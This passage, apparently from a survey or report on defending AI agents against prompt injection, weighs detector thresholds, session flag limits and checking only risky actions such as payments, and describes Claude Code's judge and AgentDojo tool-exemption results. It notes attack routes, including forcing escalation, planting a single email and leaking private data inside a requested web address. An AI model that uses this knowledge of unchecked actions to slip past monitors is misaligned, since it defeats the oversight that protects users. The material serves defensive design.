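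Review also gives attackers a new target. Arunkumar and colleagues note that an attacker who can't change the agent's decision may still force it to escalate, which stops useful work and takes up reviewers' time.

### Thresholds and checks for risky actions

A developer can loosen a detector's threshold instead of dropping the detector. Each step toward a stricter threshold stops more attacks but also blocks more work, so the break-even rule applies to each step as it does to a new layer.

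Thresholds can also apply to whole sessions. Pfister and colleagues tested a defense that ends a session after a set number of flagged messages. If a detector wrongly flags 5% of messages, ending a 20-message session at the first flag would stop 64% of legitimate sessions, but ending it at the third would stop only 8%. In the game, a limit of three flags stopped 75% of the attacks that had got past every defense, because players usually needed many attempts. At λ = 0.4, the best limit was two. Session limits help much less against an attacker who makes only one attempt, such as planting a single email.

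Developers can also run a layer only where an attack could do serious damage. In the example with 10 attacks a month, suppose 5,000 of the 100,000 tasks involve a payment or an outgoing message, and every attack needs one of these actions. If the three extra layers check only those tasks, with the same error rates, they stop as many attacks as before but block about 300 extra tasks instead of 6,000. The break-even point falls from 60,000 blocked tasks to about 3,000.

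Anthropic sorts Claude Code's actions in a similar way. Edits to files inside the project skip the judge, as the read-only tools do, because the user can review the edits through version control. The judge checks the rest, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere. Shahriar and colleagues also recommend ordering defenses by speed, so that fast filters screen requests before any slow model runs. They cite a filter that takes about 0.06 milliseconds and a layered defense that takes almost 14 seconds per task.

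The benefit depends on sorting the actions correctly. Shavit classified 44 of AgentDojo's 69 tools as lookups of the user's own data. Exempting them from the full set of checks cut the share of legitimate tasks with a blocked call from 31.1% to 23.2%, and attack success stayed at 2.0%. Also exempting the tool that opens web pages raised attack success to 5.8%. An agent can send private data to an attacker inside the web address it requests, even though opening a page looks like a lookup.
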